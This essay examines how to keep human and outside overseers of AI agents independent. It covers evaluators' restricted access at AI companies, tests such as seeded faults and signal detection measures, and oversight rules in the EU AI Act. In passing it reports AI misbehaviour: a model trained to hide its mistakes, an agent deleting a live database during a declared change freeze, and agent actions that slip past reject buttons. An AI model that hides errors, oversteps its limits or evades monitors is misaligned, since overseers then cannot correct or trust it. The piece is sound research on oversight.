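Evaluators want control of their conclusions, and companies want control of their secrets. Both can often have what they want, but they clash when the evidence for a conclusion is itself a secret. For example, an evaluator might find that a training step teaches a model to hide its mistakes. To prove this, the evaluator would have to describe the step, which the company may regard as one of its most valuable methods. The company can remove the description and leave the conclusion, but then readers can't check the reasoning and have to trust the evaluator. The evaluator's independence therefore matters more as the company removes more evidence.

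Transluce's terms go further than removing evidence and bar it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff can study at least one. The public will learn nothing from this pilot about the risks of internal use, which were one of Apollo's main reasons for embedding. The unredacted report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work and could still act on it. Transluce will also report publicly which access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

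### Two early visits to OpenAI

METR and Redwood had tried working inside OpenAI before anyone made a pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building.

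OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any redactions. Withholding details is partly justified, because a detailed account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone evade it. Keeping the existence of a redaction secret is harder to justify, because a sentence saying, for example, that OpenAI had removed two pages would warn readers that the summary was incomplete without revealing what was removed. Both nonprofits said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

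The Hugging Face investigation was planned as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from incomplete records. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back, and METR and Redwood praised the access it eventually gave.

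They also said that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that OpenAI had redacted some non-public information. They said the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and said this had influenced their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

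### Restricted reports and captured judgement

Criticism can be missing from an evaluator's public report for two reasons that look much the same from outside. The company may have withheld records or removed passages from the report, but the evaluator still knows, or at least suspects, what is missing. Or the evaluator may have come to see things as the company does and have nothing critical to report, and only this is capture of judgement. In the model, restricted access lowers the chance that the evaluator sees a fault, captured judgement lowers the chance that the evaluator recognises a visible fault, and restricted publication lowers the chance that a finding leads to action.

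There is plenty of evidence that companies restrict outside evaluators, much of it from the companies' and evaluators' own descriptions of their terms. Most of the evidence on evaluators' judgement suggests that companies have not captured it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR challenged the substance of Anthropic's argument even though it wanted to keep working with the company. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic later gave METR the widest access of any evaluator.

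METR reported on Anthropic again in November. Most of the key evidence was redacted, but the conclusion was still uncomfortable for the company. If METR's judgement had been captured, the redacted report would probably have been reassuring.

Apollo's complaint in December is weaker evidence. It shows that an evaluator will publicly criticize its host while still hoping for more access. But Apollo was defending its own ability to work, which is easier than telling people it meets every day that their model is unsafe.

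In the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood told readers that they had weighed a full account of one incident against the chance to investigate the next. OpenAI hadn't ordered them to consider future invitations, so this wasn't a restriction, and they stood by their findings, so they hadn't come to share OpenAI's view of the attack. Future access was reasonable to consider, because evaluators can't protect anyone if no company admits them. But the Fed employee who worried about pressing Goldman Sachs too hard made a similar calculation. A single decision like this isn't capture. If evaluators repeatedly soften the tone of their reports to stay welcome, the companies have captured them, even if they privately judge the companies as severely as ever.

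Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so. That kind of pressure is hard to detect from contracts or redacted pages. METR and Redwood described it voluntarily, but an evaluator who had yielded more to it might not have noticed or reported it.

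The evidence is also early. METR's staff had been inside Anthropic for only weeks when the November report appeared, and Transluce's pilot was not due to begin until December. It can't show how the same people will judge Anthropic's models after two years in its offices. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access on terms they haven't settled. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for that access while it decides how critical its first report should be.

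## How to measure whether an overseer is still independent

An overseer who has adopted the host team's views may sincerely deny it, so someone has to test the overseer's work. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that the overseer rejects, changes or stops.

A low override rate is weak evidence about whether an overseer is still independent. Suppose three loan desks each record one override per 100 proposals. On the first desk, the agent makes one mistake per 100 and the reviewer catches it. On the second, the agent makes five and a captured reviewer lets four through. On the third, the agent also makes five, but the reviewer corrects four before the formal review, as Ruth did, and overrides the fifth.

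*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that even a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining the figures with reviews of individual cases.

Regulators have the same problem. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A checklist can confirm that the loan desk has a reviewer and a reject button, but testing whether the reviewer stops bad freezes requires knowing which freezes are bad.

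### Seeded faults and blind second reviews

One way to test whether a reviewer is still independent is to plant known errors, called seeded faults, among real work and see whether the reviewer catches them. The lender's compliance department might insert a proposal to freeze the account of an invented borrower who has only changed banks. The fault has to be visible from the reviewer's position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in one of the agent's low-level commands, so a tester would learn nothing about the reviewer from a miss there.

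Crime laboratories have tried this on working staff. Accredited laboratories must test their analysts' proficiency, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, they may therefore behave differently, and the tests may overstate their accuracy. To avoid this, the Houston Forensic Science Center adds made-up cases to the normal workload in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the centre first studied how evidence reached each section, so that the made-up cases would look real. A lender would have to do similar work to give an invented borrower a believable history.

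Seeded faults are only as realistic as their writer can make them. A blind second review uses real cases instead. Someone outside the host team decides a random sample of the overseer's past cases without seeing the overseer's answers.

The second reviewer makes mistakes too. Suppose Omar has approved 300 proposals, five of them faulty. The second reviewer catches 80 percent of faults but also objects to 10 percent of sound proposals, so she will make about four correct objections and 30 mistaken ones. If the lender counted every disagreement against Omar, he would look far more lenient than he is. Someone has to investigate all 34 objections to find the four real misses. Seeded faults provide many more known errors for the same effort, so a company would do well to use both methods.

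### Lost ability or a changed threshold

A reviewer who misses more faults than before may have become worse at recognising them, or may recognise them as well as ever but need more convincing before objecting. Signal detection theory separates these two causes by treating each proposal as arousing some degree of suspicion, with the reviewer rejecting it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty proposals arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but some sound proposals arouse more than some faulty ones, so any threshold will produce some mistakes.

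The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns each rate into a distance along a bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

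A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling faulty proposals from sound ones. A higher c means the reviewer must be more suspicious before rejecting a proposal. A reviewer with H of 0.80 and F of 0.10 has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and a c of 0.22. The table compares three invented reviewers who each read 1,000 proposals with 30 faults among them.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Overrides | Faults missed |
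|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 121 | 6 |
| Embedded and lenient | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.05 | 1.03 | 34 | 15 |
| Tired or out of practice | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 112 | 15 |

The lenient reviewer and the tired one miss the same number of faults, but the lenient one can tell good proposals from bad almost as well as the outsider and mainly has a higher threshold for objecting. The tired reviewer raises as many false alarms as the outsider and catches fewer faults, which indicates a reduced ability to tell good proposals from bad.

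The override rate would mislead a manager about both reviewers. The tired reviewer overrides nearly as often as the outsider, so nothing seems wrong. The lenient reviewer's 34 overrides almost match the 30 real faults, but only 15 of those overrides are correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the agent's measured error rate, and the lenient reviewer would pass that test. Accuracy is also misleading because it depends on both a reviewer's ability and their caution, as OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, explains. The lenient reviewer decides about 97 percent of all cases correctly, compared with 90 percent for the outsider, because most proposals are sound.

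A higher threshold is consistent with capture but doesn't prove it. The lenient reviewer misses nine more faults than the outsider but wrongly holds up 78 fewer proposals, which is worthwhile if a wrong freeze does less harm than about nine needless delays. A reviewer could sincerely and reasonably believe this. The reviewer may also have raised the threshold because the agent now makes fewer mistakes, or because of automation bias. But wrong freezes hurt borrowers and delays hurt the reviewer's colleagues, so a host team is likely to influence how the reviewer weighs the two. If the lender decides in advance how many delays it would accept to prevent one wrong freeze, it can at least check whether the reviewer has moved away from that figure.

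Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used it in two online experiments, in which the information people received before and during the task changed how well they caught an AI system's errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI models that check other AI systems' recommendations, and illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 58 percent. An overseer with those rates would have a d′ of 2.12, the same as the outsider's, and a c of −1.26, which means it would catch almost every error because it readily flags recommendations, including many correct ones.

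*Beyond Accuracy* also checks whether an overseer that rejects a faulty recommendation names the rule the recommendation broke, which it calls a "right-reason hit". The same check would help with human reviewers. If Omar rejects the seeded freeze because the borrower's address looks odd, he has stopped it by luck, without identifying the rule it broke.

### How many faults a test needs

If a reviewer must catch at least six of ten seeded faults to pass, one who catches 80 percent of faults on average will fail about 3 percent of the time. A company that tested 30 such reviewers would expect one of them to fail by chance. The test is much more likely to pass a weak reviewer, since one who catches only half of all faults will pass 38 percent of the time.

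If the test seeds 50 faults and a reviewer must catch at least 33 to pass, the good reviewer would fail less than 1 percent of the time and the poor one would pass about 2 percent of the time. On the loan desk, this would mean hiding two or three faults a day among 300 daily proposals for a month. The test is impossible for a safety officer who reviews four product launches a year.

The faults in successive tests must also be equally hard to find, or a change in score may reflect the faults rather than the reviewer. This is difficult to arrange. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people caught 8 percent of the defects in one programming task and 75 percent in another, a difference that pilot sessions hadn't revealed.

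### What happened when researchers seeded an agent's code

That experiment is the closest thing to a trial of seeded faults on people who oversee an AI agent. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Although the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases.

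In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But of the 43 failures, 34 happened because the person never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Often they had just rerun the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases they had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. Counting checks would have missed nearly all of this.

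Participants' confidence was no guide either. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Reid and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished piece of work, including where they could have intervened, and recording both their accuracy and their confidence. These results suggest that the confidence ratings would mainly help identify overconfident reviewers.

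The participants had no colleagues waiting for an approval and no loyalty to a host team, so the experiment measured ability and effort rather than capture. It still shows that seeding is practical, and that how busy people look and how sure they feel are poor substitutes for it.

### Other proposed indicators

Two papers from July 2026 propose sets of indicators. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that companies measure independence instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. Kasneci and Kasneci address "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer has the formal role but no practical capacity for independent judgement. Both papers propose the first three measures in the table. Escalation rates come from Kasneci and Kasneci, and the rest come from *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Neither paper reports its own experiment.

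| Indicator | Where researchers or developers have tried it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded faults | Programmers using an agent; crime laboratories | Reviewers may recognise the test |
| Override rate | Public software projects, without the agents' true error rates | Quiet repairs lower it and false alarms raise it |
| Time per decision | Programmers using an agent | A long review may still miss the point |
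| Escalation rate | No trial reported | Few escalations may mean few problems, or fear |
| Judgement recorded before the agent's answer appears | Auditors, in a similar form | The reviewer may be right to change it |
| Misses on the agent's own faults compared with seeded ones | Similar measures on pairs of AI models | Needs a stock of the agent's known mistakes |
| Time to halt in drills | No trial reported | A drill costs the team very little |

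Time per decision is better evidence that oversight is absent than that it is present. Cigna's doctors, for example, reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim, which left no time for a review. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But they must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defects they found, so catching a defect was partly why those tasks took longer.

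The number of escalations, cases a reviewer takes to someone above or outside the team, is hard to interpret on its own. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* makes a similar point about customers' appeals, which may be few because people don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. The result of each escalation is more informative. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

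Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the agent's answer shows how often they then give way to it. If Omar's first judgement differs from the agent's in 10 percent of cases but his final decision differs in only 1 percent, he abandons nine disagreements in ten. The agent may have been right in most of them, and planting known faults in some cases would help to show whether it was. But deciding first didn't make the auditors in Moore and colleagues' study detectably less biased, so a reviewer's first judgement may already reflect the team's view, leaving no disagreement to record.

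The comparison between the agent's own faults and seeded ones addresses a subtler problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls it the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = share missed of the agent's own faults / share missed of independently seeded faults

Suppose Omar misses 20 percent of the faults that the compliance department invents but 50 percent of those that the agent makes. The ratio of the second rate to the first, ρ, is then 2.5. It would be 1 for a reviewer whose blind spots were unrelated to the agent's. We would expect a high ratio from a reviewer who has picked up the agent's way of describing cases or helped write its plan. When ρ is high, a good score on invented faults can be falsely reassuring. A tester can reduce this problem by replaying some of the agent's past mistakes with the names changed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that ρ will be higher when reviewers see the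 agent's answer first, but nobody has tested this yet.

None of these indicators shows whom the reviewer is being lenient towards. To find out, the lender can vary which team an objection would delay. Suppose compliance gives Omar recorded proposals from the same agent and randomly assigns each one to his own team or another branch. When an objection would delay the other branch, he catches 80 percent of the faults and wrongly objects to 10 percent of the sound proposals. When it would delay his own team, those rates fall to 50 and 2 percent. He distinguishes faulty proposals from sound ones about equally well in both cases, so he hasn't lost his skill. The agent is also the same, so trust in it doesn't explain the difference, and he is probably protecting his colleagues.

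Changing the employer made a difference of 8 percentage points among the auditors Moore and colleagues studied. A lender would need hundreds of cases to detect an effect that small in one reviewer. Omar might also recognise his own team's cases regardless of how they are labelled.

If the lender finds such a gap, it can ask for some of the judgements privately, with the answers going only to compliance. If Omar catches 80 percent of his own team's faults in private but only 50 percent in the shared queue, he still sees the problems but is afraid to raise them. If he catches 50 percent in both, his judgement has probably changed.

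### How the tests fail

Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Halfway through the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then caught 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before but aimed their checks better. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement. If a company saw such a rise after announcing that it was planting faults, it couldn't tell whether its everyday reviews had improved or its reviewers had started looking for the planted faults.

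The extra care may not last long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because all 11 cases came from six people. If it holds, a lender that plants a fault every Monday morning will learn little about how Omar works during the rest of the week.

An embedded overseer's colleagues can also spoil a test. An engineer on the host team may have to help insert the invented borrower, and may warn Omar out of kindness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises companies to keep their test cases secret and change them regularly. Teams can also learn to satisfy a measure without doing what it is meant to track. Omar can reject a few harmless proposals if the lender wants more overrides, or leave a case open while he answers his email if the lender sets a minimum time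 for each one.

A test of an overseer's independence can miss a reject button that doesn't work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval step to its final effect, to check whether rejecting it blocks every way the agent could carry it out. Its author's own approval queue failed this test. The paper advises running such tests in a contained copy of the system, because a failed test on the live system would be a real incident.

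Catching a fault in a test also doesn't show that an overseer would stop a launch over a real one. When Omar flags a seeded freeze, compliance tells him it was a test and the queue moves on. When he reports a real one, his colleagues may miss their targets. *LAAF* (2026) makes the effect of oversight depend partly on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override, and flagging a seeded fault has almost none. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar distinction about experiments in which an AI system is instructed to try to sabotage research. The share of attempts that a company catches indicates how much oversight it is capable of, but not quite how much it achieves in practice.

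Evidence of an overseer's willingness to object has to come from real decisions. An outsider could compare the overseer's draft findings with the final ones, count how many were dropped after a meeting with the host team, and check whether objections become rarer in the weeks before a launch. Each of these patterns could have an innocent explanation, since a draft may be wrong and the weeks before a launch are busy. Decisions to stop a launch are also rare. An evaluator who reviews three launches in two years and objects to none may have found nothing serious, and three cases are too few to show otherwise.

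## Arrangements that keep oversight separate from the team

A test can show the lender that Omar goes easy on his own team, but it won't make him less dependent on that team. To do that, the lender has to change the terms of his job. Each safeguard in the table weakens a different cause of capture.

| Safeguard | Cause it addresses | Main cost | How a company can hollow it out |
|---|---|---|---|
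| Appointment and pay outside the team | Dependence on the team's manager for a raise or promotion | A separate budget | The team's manager still writes the appraisal |
| Separate reporting line | Managers who bury or soften findings | Slower decisions | The line ends with someone who has the same targets |
| Rotation with overlap | Friendship and shared habits | Lost knowledge, and two salaries during the overlap | The newcomer copies the old reviewer |
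| Ban on producing the work one reviews | Blindness to faults in one's own ideas | Slower repairs | The reviewer makes "informal suggestions" |
| Workload limit | Too little time to object | More reviewers or slower work | The team moves the surplus into a class nobody reads |
| Authority to stop work | Needing the team's agreement before anything stops | Idle time after false alarms | A manager restarts the agent at once |
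| Protected channel for dissent | Fear of punishment | Time spent on weak complaints | Everyone can guess who complained |

### How well the evidence supports each one

Having outsiders appoint and pay overseers has the best support, because the randomised trial in Gujarat tested it, though only together with rechecks of the auditors' work. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, calls for three kinds of independence, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists as technical, managerial and financial. The checkers shouldn't be people who built the software, and they shouldn't answer to its builders or rely on the builders' budget. If a lender does no more than move Omar to the compliance department's payroll, he gains only financial independence. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop output targets from an overseer's appraisal, since a reviewer whose bonus depends on volume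 will hurry, whoever pays them.

A separate reporting line takes little to set up, but it has produced mixed results. It did little to help NASA's safety office, which lacked authority, or the New York Fed's examiners, whose own managers weakened their findings. A lender could check its reporting line by tracing what happened to the last ten objections sent up it.

There is plenty of evidence for and against rotation, since newcomers are less lenient but know less. If the old and new reviewers overlap, the old one may pass on leniency along with knowledge. The lender could reduce this risk by having the successor decide a few hundred recorded cases before the two meet. The successor could then compare the old reviewer's explanations with their own views. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a different kind of rotation, in which people move between tasks or do the same task with and without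 AI. This should help with fatigue and fading skill, but reviewers who change tasks within one team still work with the same friends.

Congress banned auditors from keeping their clients' books after a series of accounting scandals, so the ban rests on experience and argument more than on experiments. For an AI agent, a similar ban would have to cover work on the agent's plan, instructions and standing permissions, as well as on the final text. The lender could still use Ruth's help with the plan if someone else reviewed the cases handled under it.

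Good evidence shows that overload weakens review, but there is much less evidence that a limit restores it. Even fresh testers missed most of a coding agent's dangerous commands. A limit also needs a rule for the proposals beyond it. If Omar may review 100 proposals a day and the agent makes 300, the other 200 can wait, go to a second reviewer or go through unread. A lender that doesn't choose will probably let them through unread, because waiting annoys colleagues and reviewers cost money.

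An overseer with authority to stop work has to be able to stop the software as well as the staff. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a 2025 incident on a coding platform, when an agent deleted a live database although the user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating live data from development data, improving recovery and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The paper proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which reversible actions an agent may take without waiting for approval. All other actions would require approval or be prohibited. On the loan desk, the agent could flag an account immediately but couldn't freeze it.

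Keeping the agent off until someone outside the team restarts it also means that the team has to argue for restarting it. If the team's manager can restart it, Omar has to argue for keeping it off, in front of colleagues who are already behind.

Asch's participants conformed less when they answered privately, which supports giving reviewers a protected channel for reporting concerns, but some of Boeing's certification staff didn't trust the one they had. On a desk with only one reviewer, the team would know who sent an anonymous report about a frozen account. The compliance department could instead ask every reviewer each month which approval they were least comfortable with, so that answering wouldn't mark anyone as a troublemaker.

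### Judging a case before seeing the agent's answer

Some procedures protect a single decision without changing the reviewer's job. In the best known, reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and to leave a record that others can check. For example, Omar would read a borrower's payment history, write "freeze", "leave" or "can't tell", and only then open the agent's proposal.

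In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people online chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them decide first, wait for the advice or click to request it.

People relied less on wrong advice with the forcing designs than with explanations alone, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites the experiment to support judgement before verdict, but only one of the three designs required a judgement first, so the overall result supports that rule less than it appears to.

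Fogliato and colleagues tested the order in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first therefore made the radiologists more independent of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. The extra step didn't noticeably lengthen the task.

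On the loan desk, that trade may still be worthwhile for freezes, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay. But neither experiment involved an agent that works through a long plan, and both tested reliance on a machine rather than loyalty to colleagues. Deciding first did not detectably reduce the effect of loyalty among auditors, so it may help more to hide whose case is waiting, and the team's explanation of it, until Omar has recorded his view.

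Reviewers can also satisfy the rule without thinking. If the agent is right 99 percent of the time, Omar can write down whatever it usually proposes and nearly always match it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their minds. A written answer takes longer to fake than a click, but after a hundred cases Omar will have a stock reply, so the lender would do better to keep such questions for a small share of cases.

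### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply it in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

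The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. Omar would need to understand lending and the agent, and he would need the authority to reject a freeze.

Knowing about a bias may do little to reduce it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that automation bias affected experts as well as novices and persisted despite training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer sets each reviewer's queue, deadlines and bonus.

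When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of these systems, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

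A second checker helps less than simple multiplication suggests. The chance that both miss an error is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the same errors are hard for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses this formula for a model that writes code and a reviewer who checks it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm 4 percent. But suppose half of the false matches are easy and each checker confirms 5 percent of those, while the other half are lookalikes and each confirms 35 percent. Each checker still averages 20 percent, but together they confirm 6.25 percent.

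Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, complained that nobody had explained why the draft Act required two overseers for biometric systems. A second overseer might deter a dishonest one, just as a jury of twelve is harder to corrupt than a single juror. But if the aim was better judgement, he argued, the Act should have required a third, because two people are almost always too few to gain much by pooling their views.

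These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the team. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an overseer may report to a manager whose targets depend on approvals. Even the two people who confirm a biometric match may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Judges-in-the-loop* considers a similar arrangement in courts, which may rely on the judges who use a system to oversee it as well.

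Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company's data protection officer takes no instructions on how to do the job, reports directly to top management and can't be dismissed or penalized for doing it. The AI Act gives overseers nothing comparable. A court could decide that a reviewer who fears for a promotion lacks real "authority", but the text doesn't settle the point. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report violations of it. That would help Omar if he reported that the lender had no working oversight, but perhaps not if he only thought a particular freeze was unfair.

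Many companies probably won't do more than the text requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart would show only that Omar works at the company and who his manager is.

### Whether requiring an overseer can do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that legally requiring human oversight can make things worse. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm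 on the grounds that a person will check it, and when the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval.

People's poor record at stopping dangerous commands fits his first claim well. The second is harder to prove. Laux cites an experiment in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that the AI Act relies on such trust to encourage organisations to adopt AI. So oversight does make a system more credible, even undeservedly if the oversight doesn't work. But this doesn't show that agencies adopt worse algorithms because of it.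 They might have adopted the same ones without an overseer, leaving wronged citizens with nobody to reverse the decision.

Laux accepts Green's demand for evidence but has two reservations. Researchers still dispute how strong these biases are, and their strength varies with the task, so a general verdict that people can't oversee AI goes too far. Testing an overseer also requires agreement on what a good result is. Deaths and injuries are easy to count, but an agency that tests whether its overseers make decisions fairer must first decide what counts as fair. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that people's independence from a machine declines with exposure and that good design can protect it. If so, some of the failures Green describes come from how organisations arrange the work.

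Laux's own proposal borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can rely on officials partly because terms of office end and courts can overrule them. Laux would treat overseers of AI in the same way, with six principles:

- **Justification:** an institution shows that its overseers are competent, preferably with tests.
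- **Periodical mandates:** auditors serve for limited terms.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** oversight bodies check one another, so none gathers too much power.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people harmed by a decision can appeal or sue.
- **Transparency:** the public can learn how the oversight works and how well.

Laux expects all of these to improve overseers' incentives, but is less sure they will improve overseers' skill. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes, and limited terms may push auditors out just as they learn the work. Laux has no data to test these theoretical predictions. He applies limited terms only to people who review decisions afterwards, such as outside auditors. The evidence on long contact suggests that reviewers who work beside the team and approve each decision need limited terms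 at least as much.

In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) doubt that redesigning institutions is enough. They want schools, professional training and lifelong learning to develop people's ability to pause, reflect and resist a system when necessary, because this ability would stay useful as the technology changes. Their argument is also theoretical. Education should help a reviewer who can't recognise a bad freeze, but it does less for Omar, who can recognise one but whose manager controls his promotion.

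A stronger objection to institutional distrust is that it can drive good people away. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. An overseer who faces constant tests, rotation and appeals may come to prefer a job on the loan team.

### Embedded, separate or split

Instead of using a fully embedded or fully separate reviewer, the lender could split the job between an embedded adviser who gathers information and an outsider who decides. The table applies the model of seeing, judging and acting, with the same invented rates as before.

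| Design | Calculation | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fully separate reviewer | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 32% |
| Fully embedded, independent | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 65% |
| Fully embedded, captured | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 29% |
| Split, adviser passes on every fault seen | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 65% |
| Split, adviser passes on 60% of them | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 39% |
| Split, captured adviser chooses which cases to send | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 23% |

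In the last design, a fault reaches the outsider only if the adviser notices it, considers it a fault and is willing to report it. The outsider must then also judge it and act on it. This works worse than leaving the captured reviewer in charge, and it costs two salaries. The adviser should therefore supply facts about cases that somebody else, or a fixed rule, has selected.

The split beats the separate reviewer as long as the adviser passes on more than half of the faults they see. It does better still if the outsider also reads some of the records directly. If the adviser passes on 60 percent and the outsider finds 40 percent of the faults that didn't come through the adviser, the outsider sees about 69 percent of all faults and stops 56 percent. These figures are probably optimistic, since the faults an adviser overlooks are likely to be hard for anyone to spot.

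### The split on an insurance claims team

Suppose an insurer's AI agents handle claims for water damage in homes. They read the file, order an inspection and propose to pay, reduce or refuse the claim. Twelve claims handlers work with them. The insurer divides the roles so that Ines advises and Paul decides.

| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Appoints and pays | The board's risk committee, for both Ines and Paul |
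| Informs | Ines, who sits with the handlers and collects the agents' records and the team's explanations |
| Decides | Paul, who works elsewhere, rules on every proposed refusal above €5,000 and can suspend an agent |
| Hears the team's appeals | A panel of three people from outside the claims department |
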